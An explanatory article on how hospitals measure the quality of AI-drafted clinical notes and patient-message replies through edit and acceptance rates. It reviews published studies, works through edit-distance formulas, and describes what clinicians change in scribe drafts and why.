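# Edit rates and acceptance rates as measures of the quality of AI drafts in health care

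## What are edit rates and acceptance rates, and why are they used to monitor AI drafts?

The edit rate of an AI drafting tool is how much of its text clinicians change before they sign or send it, usually given as a share of the words or characters. The acceptance rate, which studies often call utilization, is the share of drafts that clinicians use, with or without changes. Hospitals and clinics have quickly taken up generative models, which produce new text from instructions and source material, to draft visit notes, replies to patients' online portal messages, and discharge summaries. A clinician reviews each draft, makes any necessary changes, and signs or sends the result.

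Hospitals want to know how good AI drafts are, but checking the text against a recording or a chart is slow. Edits and acceptances leave traces in software that is already running, so hospitals, vendors and researchers use them as a proxy signal, an easily measured substitute for draft quality.

### From draft to signature

An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note from it. The practitioner then reviews, revises and approves the draft, according to Leung, Coristine and Benis in *AI Scribes in Health Care* (2025). Guo, Hu and colleagues, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), studied two commercial scribes that work inside the hospital's electronic health record at the University of California, Irvine. Each scribe drafts up to four sections: the history of the present illness,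 the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan, which covers the diagnosis and next steps. The clinician chooses which sections to insert into the note. An inserted section counts as accepted, and one left out counts as unused, whatever the reason.

The clinician then edits the draft. Suppose the patient has epilepsy and the draft plan contains the line "Keppra one pump BID" (Keppra is an anti-seizure drug, and BID means twice a day). The clinician changes "one pump" to "500 mg" and, further down, "due to" to "likely due to". Guo and colleagues give both changes as examples. The hospital now has the draft section and the final one. A program compares them word by word and lists the insertions, deletions and replacements, and the edit rate comes from that list. Here the list contains a two-word replacement and a one-word insertion, but it doesn't show that the first corrects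 a drug dose and the second changes how sure the clinician sounds.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital in Groningen in the spring of 2024. A model first sorted each incoming message into one of four categories (general, results, medications, paperwork). Each category had its own prompt, which combined instructions with the patient's message and selected facts from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. A second model, GPT-4, wrote the draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft, then chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let clinicians send the draft immediately, and the hospital required them to review it before sending. An audit log recorded when the clinician last viewed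 the message, began the reply and sent it.

In this workflow, clinicians accept a draft by starting their reply from it, which they did in 58% of replies. Starting from a blank reply is the closest equivalent to an override. The override rate is the share of suggestions or alerts that clinicians dismiss. It is better suited to tools such as drug-interaction warnings, which clinicians either heed or close.

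Starting a reply from a draft is weak evidence that the clinician used it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues scored how closely the wording of each draft matched the reply the clinician sent. Of the 529 replies that began from a draft, 302 had a match of less than 10%. They note that some clinicians may have selected the draft by accident when they meant to start from a blank reply. The 58% acceptance rate therefore includes some replies in which the clinician used almost none of the draft.

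One of their examples also shows how hard it is to tell from an edit why it was made. The draft told a patient that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and that it would be best to send the sample after that. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation), asked the patient to wait four weeks, and explained what would follow if the value was high. This is a heavy edit by any word count, but it is hard to say whether the draft was wrong. Three weeks may have been a mistake for this test, or a reasonable answer that the clinician chose to make more cautious.

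### Why drafts need watching after launch

Testing a drafting tool once before buying it is not enough, because vendors keep changing their products. In *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026), Biro, Pines and colleagues note that vendors update the prompts, parameters and underlying models, while clinicians change their behaviour as they get used to the tool. They conclude that hospitals have to monitor continuously. (Two of the five work for Suki, a company that sells an ambient scribe.) Hospitals mostly cannot rely on regulators to do this for them. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out in *AI Scribes* (2026) that many commercial scribes fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and without a regulator's demand for safety testing, a vendor has little commercial reason to publish safety data.

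A tool that did well in the pilot may also do worse later because the patients or the work have changed, even if the tool has not. For example, a clinic may take on a new population, coding rules may shift, or a department may reorganize its visits. For reasons like these, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to audit their clinical documentation continually, and to collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

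Monitoring is easier for software that makes predictions than for software that writes drafts. If a model estimates which patients will deteriorate, the hospital finds out within days who did and can compare the model's estimates with what happened. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) recommends several indicators for monitoring deployed systems, including some that require a known right answer, such as calibration and false-positive rates, and others that can be measured without one, such as override rates and user response times.

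A visit note has no single correct version, since two good physicians will write up the same visit differently and both notes may be fine. What to compare an AI note with is also debatable. Ekstrom (2026) argues in *Beyond Time Saved* that evaluators should compare AI notes with verbatim transcripts and also with notes that the same clinician and their peers wrote themselves, because handwritten and typed notes have plenty of omissions too. Automatic scores of textual similarity are cheaper, but Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that these scores do not identify the deviations that could harm a patient. For example, a wrong dose and a harmless synonym can differ from the reference text by the same number of words.

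A comparison from the Veterans Health Administration, the health system for US military veterans, suggests that AI drafts are not yet as good as what clinicians write themselves, which makes monitoring them more important. In April 2026 Ashok Reddy and colleagues published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* a test of 11 ambient scribes on five simulated primary care visits, with trained actors as the patients. The visits were for lower back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, an appointment with a pharmacist, and a heart failure follow-up with a nurse. Two recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and one had speakers wearing masks. For each visit the 11 scribes and three human clinicians each wrote a note from the same audio, according to NEJM Clinician, and six raters who did not know which notes came from software scored them all. The raters used a modified version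 of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which covers ten qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization, each scored on a five-point scale, for a maximum of 50.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher than the AI scribes' notes in all five visits. The gap was widest in the back pain visit, where the clinicians scored 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes scored 20.3, but that visit was far from typical. When Reddy and colleagues pooled the visits, the scribes' largest deficit on any of the ten qualities was 1.23 points, for thoroughness (HealthDay, 2026). The average gap was therefore at most about 12 points, which is still large. Noise and masks widened the gap.

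The test was somewhat artificial because the clinicians were writing from recordings of strangers' visits, outside their normal work. The vendors' contracts also kept Reddy and colleagues from interpreting results for particular products, so a hospital cannot use the comparison to judge whether its own scribe is one of the better ones. For anyone interested in edit rates, a bigger limit is that the raters scored the drafts before any clinician had edited them. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, noted in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that the study leaves out the note that goes into the chart. Reddy and colleagues did establish that the drafts contain a good deal to correct. They advise treating a scribe's output as a draft that requires review and editing, an arrangement that relies heavily on the reviewer.

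### The appeal of the proxy

Reddy and colleagues needed 30 raters to score roughly 70 notes. No hospital will repeat that every time a vendor changes a prompt. Lighter forms of expert review also take work, though less of it. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated fewer than 5% of the AI scribe's notes.

Edit and acceptance rates look attractive compared with audits. In principle they cover every draft, including those an auditor would never sample. They require no extra work, because clinicians already edit the drafts. They are also available immediately, so a hospital could see a change in the week after an update instead of in the next year's audit. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the Davis pilot, call the vendor's figure for the percentage edited "more easily obtainable" than ratings and treat it as a secondary indicator of note quality. In practice, technical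 problems at the vendor meant that the Davis team got note-by-note edit figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes.

Others use the measures in much the same way. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) lists edit distance, a count of the changes that turn one text into another, among the common metrics for AI-drafted replies. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) describes a medical group's survey of note quality that listed the proportion of the note that needed editing alongside accuracy, thoroughness and tone, as if it were the same kind of quality. Biro and colleagues explain that vendors rely on use rates because they can see them but seldom have access to a hospital's data on how the work is going.

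### What the proxy takes for granted

People who treat a low edit rate as a sign of good drafts assume that clinicians notice and fix what is wrong with a draft, and that they change little else. Either assumption can be wrong.

An edit does not always mean that the draft contained an error. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians, who corrected mistakes but also edited to satisfy billing rules, protect themselves legally and shorten drafts that were too long. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the patient later turned out to have it. Other changes are ungrounded edits, which rest on information that nobody gave the model. For example, a physician who feels a lump during an exam but doesn't mention it aloud has to add it to the note by hand, however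 well the scribe summarized what it recorded. A faithful draft can therefore have a high edit rate.

Errors that go unedited are the more dangerous failure because they make a bad draft look good. Omissions are especially easy to miss because the text around them usually reads well. *For the record* (2026), a review of ambient voice technology, points out that the reader has to recognize what is absent to catch one. Reviewers are also short of time and prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Over time, they may also lose skills by leaving tasks to a machine, known as deskilling, which Ekstrom considers plausible for scribe users but not yet demonstrated.

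An error that reviewers miss in an AI draft becomes part of the signed note or the message the patient reads. Klang (2026) warns that clinicians and software copy, summarize and code the text of signed notes, and that other AI tools reuse it as input, so a small mistake can compound across a patient's record.

Some invented numbers show how the two failures combine. Call the share of draft errors that the reviewing clinician notices and corrects the detection rate, and count one change for each corrected error. Then

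changes = (errors in drafts × detection rate) + changes made for other reasons

signed errors = errors in drafts × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a clinic's AI drafts contain 80 errors in a week. Clinicians correct 60 of them, a detection rate of 75%, and make another 100 changes for style, billing or added context. The software counts 160 changes, and 20 errors go into the record. Some months later, clinicians still make 100 other changes a week, but the total has fallen to 130. The vendor may have improved the model, so that the drafts contain only 40 errors and clinicians, still catching 75%, correct 30 and miss 10. Or the drafts may still contain 80 errors, but the clinicians, who are now busier and trust the drafts more, correct only 30 and miss 50.

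## How is an edit rate calculated?

A program that calculates an edit rate needs a rule for where one change ends and the next begins, and a length to divide the number of changes by. Vendors and researchers choose different rules and lengths, so two hospitals whose clinicians edit in exactly the same way can report very different edit rates.

### Lining up the texts and counting

The program first splits the draft and the signed text into units, usually words, and lines up what the two have in common. Take a draft of ten words (metformin is a diabetes drug):

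Patient denies chest pain. Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily.

A clinician who likes abbreviations might sign this instead:

Pt denies CP. Continue metformin 500 mg BID.

Guo and colleagues lined up their drafts and final notes with the Myers diff, an algorithm programmers use to compare versions of code. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, here "denies", "Continue", "metformin", "500" and "mg". The draft's other five words are deletions and the signed text's three new words are insertions, which makes eight changes. Software often merges a deletion and an insertion at the same spot into one replacement. If it counts each merged stretch once, there are three changes.

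The Levenshtein distance gives another answer. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single units that turns one text into the other. Here the clinician substitutes "Pt" for "Patient", "CP" for "chest" and "BID" for "twice", and deletes "pain" and "daily", so the distance is five. To be sure that no shorter route exists, the program fills in a grid. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the signed text. Then

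D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1 and D(i − 1, j − 1) + c

where c is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they differ. The three options stand for deleting a word, inserting a word, and keeping or substituting one. The grid starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, since turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, and its last cell holds the distance between the full texts.

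### Dividing by a length

Longer drafts give clinicians more to change, so raw counts of edits can mislead. For *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had resident physicians at NYU Langone Health improve two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a model and one by the patient's own physicians. The residents weren't told which was which. They changed an average of 617 characters in the AI summaries and 782 in the physicians', a difference that could easily be chance. Because the AI summaries were longer, Small and colleagues divided each count by the length of the original or the edited version, whichever had more characters. The resulting edit rates were 31.5% for the AI summaries and 44.8% for the physicians', a clear difference.

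The vendor of the scribe at Davis divided by the length of the final note. Taylor and colleagues give its formula as

share retained = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ words in the final note)

where additions, substitutions and deletions all count as edits. The edit rate is the part after the minus sign. For the abbreviated note it is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%, although no fact has changed. Suppose the clinician had instead left the wording alone and changed 500 mg to 1000 mg. That is one edit in ten words, an edit rate of 10%, and it doubles the amount of the drug in the patient's plan.

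The formula can also produce a negative share, because deleted words count as edits but not toward the length of the note. If the clinician removes the whole metformin sentence because the medication list already covers it, there are six edits and only four words left. The edit rate is 150% and the share retained is −50%, even though 40% of the draft remains. When the only edits are deletions, the share is negative whenever the clinician cuts more than half of the draft. The highest edit rate that Taylor and colleagues list for any note is exactly 100%. Perhaps nobody cut that heavily, but a cap in the vendor's software seems at least as likely.

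Dividing by the final length also makes cuts look bigger than additions. If a clinician deletes 20 words from a 100-word draft, the edit rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. Adding 20 words instead gives 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. A scribe that writes 20 words too many therefore scores worse than one that leaves out 20, even though omissions are harder to spot.

The table applies four formulas to the two revisions of the metformin note.

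| Formula | Dose changed to 1000 mg | Rewritten with abbreviations |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits ÷ words in the final text | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% |
| Word edits ÷ words in the longer text | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
| Inserted and deleted words ÷ words in the final text | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% | 8 ÷ 8 = 100% |
| Character edits ÷ characters in the longer text | 2 ÷ 66 = 3% | 26 ÷ 65 = 40% |

The harmless rewrite scores at least five times as high as the dose change under all four formulas. The rewrite's score ranges from 40% to 100% depending on the formula, so an edit rate means little to anyone who doesn't know which formula was used. Smaller settings also change the rate. If the program counts each full stop as a word, the 62.5% in the first row drops to 50%.

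### Scores that aim at meaning

The simplest alternatives to counting edits are word-overlap scores, which count the words and short runs of words that two texts share. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is mainly the share of the machine's runs that also occur in a reference text. ROUGE, which comes from summarization, is mainly the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the machine's text. For single words, nine of the draft's ten remain after the dose change and five remain after the abbreviations, so overlap scores rank the two revisions in the same order as edit rates do. Overlap scores also reduce a whole note to one number, and Guo and colleagues object that such a number does not show what the clinician changed.

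Embeddings deal with the abbreviations better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. "Pt" and "Patient" ought to land near each other. Unfortunately, so will most versions of the same note. Small and colleagues also measured their residents' edits this way and defined semantic change as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The residents had changed 31.5% of the AI summaries by characters, but the semantic change was 2.4%. To explain the scale, Small and colleagues point out that a note about pneumonia is more similar to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. On a scale that has to accommodate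 knee replacements, two accounts of one patient's pneumonia will be almost identical whatever the clinician corrected.

A single wrong word can have little effect on such a score. In slides from an April 2026 workshop, published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting this means changing one word, and both versions are about the same patient and drug.

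Other measures compare only the medical content, or give it extra weight. MEDCON, for example, matches the clinical terms in two texts. If the software maps CP to chest pain, such a score can correctly treat them as the same. But a score that matches only the names of drugs and conditions would also ignore the change in metformin dose, because the drug's name stays the same. To catch that change, someone has to include doses in the comparison and decide how much a dose should weigh against, say, the duration of a symptom. Hospitals could reasonably differ on that clinical judgement.

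One way to hedge is to use several distances side by side. Garcia-Agundez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do so in *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation*, which combines lexical, semantic and clinical edit distances (roughly, distances in wording, in overall meaning and in medical content). Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, consider these distances coarse proxies: they can help track whether clinically meaningful edits are present, but they do not characterize the content that changed. (Several of the *Actionable Feedback* team work or have interned at Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe.)

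Jeong and colleagues instead count atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change that serves a single intention of the clinician, and all changes made for the same reason belong to one atomic edit. The three abbreviations plausibly count as one edit, as does the new dose. This is fairer than a count of five against one, but it still gives the two revisions the same count. The method also requires inferring what the clinician intended. Jeong and colleagues used a language model for this, and its only evidence was the draft and the revised text.

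### Comparing a draft with its own descendant

All of these scores compare the draft with a second text, which in routine use is the signed version that began as the draft. The largest example comes from Quirónsalud, a Spanish hospital network that built its own scribe. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) covers the scribe's use in 2.3 million visits between September 2024 and December 2025. For each field of the visit form, the network's software computed the cosine similarity between the AI's text and the text the clinician approved. Where the field was a list of options, a different choice scored zero. The score for a visit was the unweighted average of its field scores, so a trivial field counted as much as the diagnosis.

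The monthly averages stayed between 87.4% and 89.2%. (Alcázar-Peral and colleagues give an overall average of 89.32%, which is oddly higher than any of the monthly ones.) They call this measure semantic agreement and treat it as a proxy for the quality and safety of the documentation. However, agreement is 100% whether a clinician signs a draft without reading it or carefully reads a flawless one. An error that the clinician misses is in both texts, so it raises the score.

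Alcázar-Peral and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the measure does not capture omissions or the clinical relevance of a difference, and that it may overestimate agreement, partly because the embeddings came from the scribe's own software. Although the measured agreement was nearly 90%, clinicians in the network who answered their surveys rated the quality of the transcription, on a scale from 0 to 10, at an average of only 4.1 in May 2025 and 5.1 in July. These averages are unreliable because only 15% and 8% of those invited answered, but Alcázar-Peral and colleagues suspect that people who liked the tool were more likely to reply, which would have raised the averages.

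Researchers can avoid the circularity by comparing drafts with text that clinicians wrote independently. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, did this for replies to patients' portal messages. They paid clinicians to write good replies, without the time pressure of a normal working day, and had language models draft replies to the same messages. A further model then took each sentence of the clinician's reply and looked for matching content in the draft. A sentence without a match is an expected addition, because the clinician would have to write it. Whatever remains unmatched in the draft is an expected deletion. From these they calculate

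precision = matches ÷ (matches + expected deletions)

recall = matches ÷ (matches + expected additions)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If additions and deletions take equal effort, edit-F1 estimates how much of the editing work the draft saves. Three small models without special adaptation averaged 0.10 on 300 real messages. The average was 0.58 when Seegmiller and colleagues only checked whether the draft covered the same themes as the clinician's reply, such as questions about symptoms or plans for tests. The drafts often covered the right themes but seldom contained the specific facts and instructions the clinician had chosen.

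These figures can't be compared directly with the Spanish 89%, because the texts, models and measures all differ. They are also biased in the opposite direction, since a draft that gives sound advice in a different form from the clinician's own reply loses points, even though that clinician might have been happy to send it. A hospital can't monitor its drafts this way every week, because its clinicians would have to write every reply twice.

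### The human-targeted edit rate

The same dilemma arose in machine translation twenty years ago, and the edit rate for AI drafts resembles the solution that researchers found there. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, began with a translation edit rate, or TER:

TER = fewest edits that turn the machine's translation into a reference translation ÷ average number of words in the references

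TER counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of single words, as well as shifts. A shift moves a run of words to another place and counts as one edit, however long the run. If a physician moves a 40-word paragraph to the end of a section in a clinical note, TER would count one edit, while Levenshtein distance can count up to 80, because each word is deleted in one place and inserted in another.

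"A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation" gives the example of a machine translation that reads "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". The reference translation is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". TER counts one shift, two substitutions and one insertion, and divides these four edits by the 13 words of the reference to get 31%, though the machine translation lacks only the word "American". BLEU gives it 32.3 out of 100.

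Snover and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing good translations for their wording, so they had people edit the machine's output until it was fluent and meant the same as the reference translations. They then counted the edits between the output and the edited version to get the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. On 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems, the average edit rate fell from 49.6% with ordinary references to 33.5%, so about a third of the apparent errors had been differences in wording.

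HTER also compares a text with its own edited version, but under conditions that a busy clinic doesn't have. The editors had four correct translations to consult and spent three to seven minutes on each sentence. Snover and colleagues coached them to make as few changes as possible, because editors without that incentive produce much higher rates. Other editors then checked the results without seeing the machine's version. Their corrections raised the average rate, since the first editors had tended to leave in the machine's small mistakes. Snover and colleagues also kept the length of the edited text out of the denominator, where the formula at Davis has it, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise lower their rates by favouring long versions.

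With these precautions, HTER correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of two human judges, whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.48. However, this test covered only two systems and one language pair. *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2016) repeated it with 131 systems, nine language pairs and at least 15 ratings per translation. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.78, so the edit rate accounted for about 30% to 60% of the variation in rated quality. Plain TER, with independent references, did much worse, at between 0.04 and 0.51. People's edits to a text therefore do contain information about its quality. But the editors in this study were asked only to correct the meaning and grammar with as few changes as possible. Clinicians also edit for other reasons, so their edit rates probably follow quality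 less closely. Even for translation, the paper recommends direct ratings by people over HTER as the standard for testing systems that predict quality.

### From single drafts to a hospital's figure

The edit rate also depends on which drafts the hospital includes. Suppose clinicians use 60 of 100 drafts, changing 10% of each, and ignore the other 40. The edit rate is 10% if the hospital leaves out the unused drafts and 46% if it treats them as completely rewritten. Leaving them out is easier, because an unused draft has no final version to compare it with, but it removes the drafts that clinicians liked least. Whole sections can be left out for the same reason. Yazdany writes that she doesn't use the scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that section is part of how she thinks through a case, so her edit rate could reflect only the sections she keeps. Research samples can have the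 opposite problem. Guo and colleagues wanted to study edits, so they sampled only notes that contained some, and an average over their sample would be too high for the hospital as a whole.

Copied text causes a similar problem. Suppose a physician accepts a 200-word draft unchanged and pastes in 300 words from an earlier note. A program that compares the draft with the complete note counts 300 insertions in 500 words, an edit rate of 60%, while one that compares only the drafted section reports 0%. Pasted text can also lower the rate. If the physician makes 20 edits to the draft, and the program ignores the pasted text when it counts edits but includes it in the length, the rate drops from 10% to 4%. If the scribe is a separate app and the physician copies the draft into the health record before editing it, the vendor may see no edits.

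The edit rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one clinician writes 800 notes in a month and changes 5% of each, while a colleague writes ten and changes 65% of each. The average over all notes is just under 6%, but the average over the two clinicians is 35%. These numbers are invented but realistic, since physicians in the Davis pilot produced between 10 and 809 notes each, with average edit rates from 1.9% to 69.3%. If the two clinicians later write 400 notes each, the average over all notes rises to 35%, although neither has changed how they edit and the scribe is no worse. The average over clinicians stays at 35%, but in the first month it gives one clinician's ten notes as much weight as the other's 800.

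Another option is to pool the words from all the notes, which gives the longest notes the most weight. If a clinician completely rewrites a 20-word draft and leaves a 980-word draft alone, the average of the two notes' edit rates is 50%, but the pooled edit rate is 2%.

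## What do clinicians change in AI-drafted notes, and why?

Most of the evidence on what clinicians change comes from the University of California, Irvine, whose health system stores the AI draft of each note section alongside the version the clinician signed. Researchers there have read a small number of these pairs closely, used software to analyze tens of thousands more, and asked clinicians why they make edits.

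### The subjects of the edits

The Keppra example comes from a content analysis in which Guo and colleagues sampled 200 edited notes from September 2024 to August 2025, using quotas to include all 33 specialties and both vendors. The notes came from 73 clinicians, who had made 1,804 changes to the drafts: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions.

A changed word means little on its own, so Guo and colleagues grouped the changes into 713 edit units, each the smallest run of whole sentences that contains a change. Eight coders, all doctoral students with experience in health informatics, then marked which of 11 codes applied to each unit. Most of the codes are for clinical subjects, and each unit received nearly two codes on average.

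Tests, procedures and lab orders appeared most often, in 40.0% of units, followed by symptoms (30.3%), medications (27.3%), diagnoses (25.9%), past medical history (18.9%) and social circumstances (17.8%). Changes to wording and style were much rarer. Clinicians swapped lay and medical terms in 7.2% of units, changed abbreviations in 4.5%, adjusted how certain a statement sounded in 4.1%, and altered the tone towards the patient in 3.1%.

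The 40.0% covers all edits about tests, including those that corrected no error, because the code records only the subject of an edit. When a clinician deleted the line "EEG not done", the deletion counted as a test edit whether or not the patient had had an EEG. The codebook also had no code for cutting or moving text, although Guo and colleagues found many such edits when they looked for broader patterns. Clinicians turned paragraphs into bullet points, removed duplicate passages and moved surgical history under its own heading. A physician who deletes an accurate but redundant sentence about an MRI scan therefore adds to the total for tests. Some edits looked like factual corrections, such as changing a past hospitalization to an emergency department visit, but Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the draft or the clinician was right.

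The coders agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.568. Kappa compares the agreement between two coders with what they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each apply the code for tests to 40% of the units. They would agree on 52% of units by chance alone (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), so a kappa of 0.568 would mean that they agree on about 79% and disagree on about one in five. The team settled disagreements by discussion, but I doubt that the gap between 27.3% and 25.9% is meaningful.

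A bigger limit is that the sample includes only notes that clinicians edited, so it can't show how many drafts they sign unchanged or which errors they leave in. If clinicians always notice a wrong dose but seldom notice a wrong detail about the patient's home life, dose edits will outnumber home-life edits in the sample even if the drafts contained both errors equally often.

### The reasons clinicians give

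In January and February 2026, Guo and colleagues showed examples of edits to 30 Irvine clinicians, half in primary care and half in other specialties, and asked why someone would make them. Twenty-six said they edit to make notes more professional or quicker to read. Twenty-five mentioned adding the precision their specialty expects, and the same number mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record.

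These are counts of people rather than edits, so they don't show that corrections are the rarest edits. The examples also came from patterns the researchers had already identified, which may have prompted some of the answers. Nearly all the participants had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, and clinicians who gave up on it early are missing.

The errors they described were sometimes serious. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy order, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. A third described drugs the clinician prescribes for overactive bladder as treatment for recurrent urinary infections, which made the prescription look like a mistake.

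Requests for specialty detail are harder to classify. A draft might mention a fractured wrist without saying where the fracture was or what type of surgery was involved. Rheumatologists wanted the note to state whether disease activity was low, moderate or high. Several clinicians added that the patient had denied certain symptoms, which can matter as much to a diagnosis as the symptoms the patient has. The clinicians remembered asking about the denied symptoms, so in those cases the scribe had probably left out something said during the visit.

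Clinicians also edit drafts to meet billing and insurance rules. Some visits are billed by time, so clinicians write down the options they discussed and rejected as well as the treatment they chose. A neurosurgeon explained that insurers want evidence of a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before they approve an operation. A draft can therefore describe the conversation accurately but lack the evidence needed for approval.

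Clinicians edited the drafts for style so that the chart wouldn't read like a transcript. One clinician asks patients whether they have black stool, because few patients know the word "melena", but wants the note to say "patient denies melena". Others shortened drafts they found too long.

### Translating, cutting and hedging

The melena example suggests that clinicians spend much of their editing time translating everyday language into medical language. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, applying a dictionary that maps lay terms to clinical ones to 71,173 drafted sections. They counted a translation when a lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent appeared there for the first time, for example when "high blood pressure" became "hypertension".

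Cho and colleagues found 7,576 translations of lay terms into clinical ones, in 5.8% of sections. They calculate that these account for 1.2% of the lay terms that clinicians deleted, but their section-by-section counts of deletions imply a share of about 0.7%. The dictionary will have missed some translations. But if clinicians had mainly been translating, clinical terms should have become more common, and instead they fell by 29.1%, almost the same as the 28.1% fall in lay terms. Cho and colleagues conclude that clinicians mostly compress and reorganize what the scribe wrote.

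Some of that compression may come from sections that clinicians never used. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, also worked with Irvine drafts and found that 32,034 of 98,331 sections had no final text. With those removed, the average section grew slightly, from 205 words in the draft to 210 after editing. Cho and colleagues don't mention excluding such sections. If their data include many of them, every term in those sections counts as a deletion.

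Zhou and colleagues found that editing can make a note worse by adding words that could stigmatize patients. The share of sections with at least one term from their list rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% after editing. These totals are a crude measure, because many of the listed terms, such as "control" and "failure", are harmless in context. The counts for some individual terms are clearer evidence. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and added "morbid obesity" 100 times and removed it 10 times.

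Hedges such as "likely" or "may" are a small part of editing, and clinicians add them for different reasons. In the interviews, one clinician complained that a draft stated a diagnosis as definite after they had said "possibly". Restoring the hedge in that case corrects an error. Another clinician wrote "low suspicion for lupus" for legal protection.

A larger study of hedging at Irvine is less conclusive than it first appears. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 536 hedging terms to compare 62,811 drafted sections with their final versions. Judged only by the sentences that clinicians reworded, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. Clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381.

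However, the reworded passages also grew, from an average of 12.75 words to 19.8 in the sections that had a hedge before or after editing. That works out at about 5.5 hedges per 100 words before editing and 5.3 after, so the hedges became no denser. The list also has 386 terms that signal doubt and only 46 that signal confidence, so almost any added text will tend to register as a shift towards doubt. Clinicians do sometimes soften a draft deliberately. Their most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which they made 71 times. But the figures don't establish that clinicians hedge more than the scribes do overall, and in more than 2,500 sections they hedged less.

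### Individual habits

How much a note changes also depends on who edits it. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how much lay vocabulary they removed and how often they left it unchanged. Most, 175, were moderate editors. Another 28 removed an average of 142 clinical terms, more than the average draft contained, so they seem to have discarded long drafts rather than edited them. The remaining four made no measurable change to the vocabulary of any section.

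Cho and colleagues fixed the number of groups at three in advance, so the method would have produced three groups from any data. Still, the differences are large, as they were among the Davis physicians, and specialty did not clearly explain them. The four who changed nothing probably did not just receive flawless drafts, since their moderate colleagues left the lay vocabulary unchanged in only 5.5% of sections. They may have been content with wording that others would have changed, or they may not have been reading closely.

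### Additions in an emergency department

Reviewers need to know what was said to tell whether the scribe omitted information or never received it. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) had the transcripts for *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. Their study followed 20 doctors at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne who used a scribe for 248 patients over four weeks in mid-2025. Some doctors had it transcribe the consultation, some dictated to it afterwards, and some did both.

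The doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. In total, they added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, so these drafts were too short. The clinicians interviewed at Irvine, by contrast, had complained that drafts were too long. The doctors most often revised the history of the presenting illness and the management plan.

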